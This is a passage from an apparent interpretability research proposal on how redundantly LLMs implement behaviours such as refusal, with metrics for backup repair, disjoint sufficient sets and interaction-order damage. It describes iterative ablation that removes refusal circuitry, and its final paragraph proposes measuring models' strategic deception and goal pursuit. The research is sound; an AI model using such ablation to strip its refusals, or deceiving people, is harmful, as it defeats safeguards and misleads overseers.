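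Each behaviour needs a continuous margin. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) uses the difference between the logits of the most probable refusal and compliance tokens, scaled so that 0 means a patch has no effect and 1 means it fully produces the behaviour of the other prompt. IOI and true-or-false lying could use the same scale. Researchers should also score full answers and exclude incoherent ones, which could otherwise be mistaken for a loss of refusal, as in Reblitz-Richardson's test of GPT-OSS-20B.

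For this test, researchers would first run a standard search and ablate whatever it finds. They would then use co-ablation to find the components that have become more important, remove those too, and repeat until the margin disappears. In each round, they would also remove a random group of the same size and check the model's predictions on unrelated text. If general ability collapses before the behaviour does, the result for that behaviour is inconclusive.

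Computing time should not be a serious obstacle. At the speed Gong and colleagues report for Llama 3.1 8B, thirty rounds of testing all 1,024 heads would take about an hour and a half per behaviour.

### What to report

The fraction repaired compares the loss of margin when other components can respond with the loss when researchers freeze them at their original outputs:

fraction repaired = 1 − (loss with components free) / (loss with components frozen).

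In Gong and colleagues' IOI experiment, removing the name movers caused a loss of 0.28, and freezing the eight documented backups as well increased the loss to 0.85. Those backups therefore repaired 1 − 0.28/0.85 = 67% of the loss. Researchers should calculate this share separately for components that oppose the behaviour in the intact model, because a component that merely opposes it less after the removal would otherwise count as a backup.

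A second measure is the number of disjoint sufficient sets. These sets share no components, and each can sustain the behaviour after researchers remove the other sets from the full model. Three interchangeable heads would count as three sets, while three heads in an AND gate would count as one. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* showed with two IOI circuits that testing each set in isolation is not enough. If every pathway needs the same early component, the count will be one even when later parts have backups, so researchers should repeat the count with that component left intact.

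The third measure is damage by interaction order. The damage is all first-order in an ADDER gate and all third-order with three interchangeable heads. Since positive and negative terms can cancel, researchers should report the sizes of the terms as well as their sum.

Measuring every order is possible only for small sets. Senthil Kumar points out that a circuit with 13 connections has 78 pairs and 8,192 subsets, while one with 400 connections has 2^400 subsets. Retraining a model to have smaller circuits would make the calculation easier, but it could remove the backups. A better option is to treat the components removed in each round as one group. Ten groups have only 1,024 combinations, though grouping would miss backups within a group.

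### What the results would mean

The table shows how to interpret different levels of redundancy, provided that the three measures broadly agree.

| Narrow harmless | Broad harmless | Broad safety-relevant | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | High | Safety-relevant behaviours are more redundant |
| Low | High | High | Breadth explains the difference |
| Similar | Similar | Similar | There is no general difference |
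| High | High | Low | Safety-relevant behaviours are less redundant |

The narrow safety-relevant behaviours are a test of the first interpretation. If safety relevance itself makes a behaviour more redundant, they should also be more redundant than IOI or a narrow factual task. Fine-tuning is the likelier explanation if refusal and answer format are similarly redundant but differ in redundancy from abilities learned in pretraining.

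A behaviour might also take many rounds to remove but show almost no repair and mostly first-order damage, which would suggest that its implementation is distributed and has no backups. Repeating the test in models with different refusal training would show whether the result holds beyond one training recipe.

Strategic deception and goals are harder to fit into this test, because a model can mislead someone or pursue an aim in many ways. For deception, researchers could compare the probabilities of an honest and a deceptive sentence after the same text, then check whether the model deceives later in its answer. For goals, they could start with a target on a grid and measure the margin between moves towards it and moves away. They would have to erase the goal from the model's written reasoning as well as its activations, or the model could read it again.
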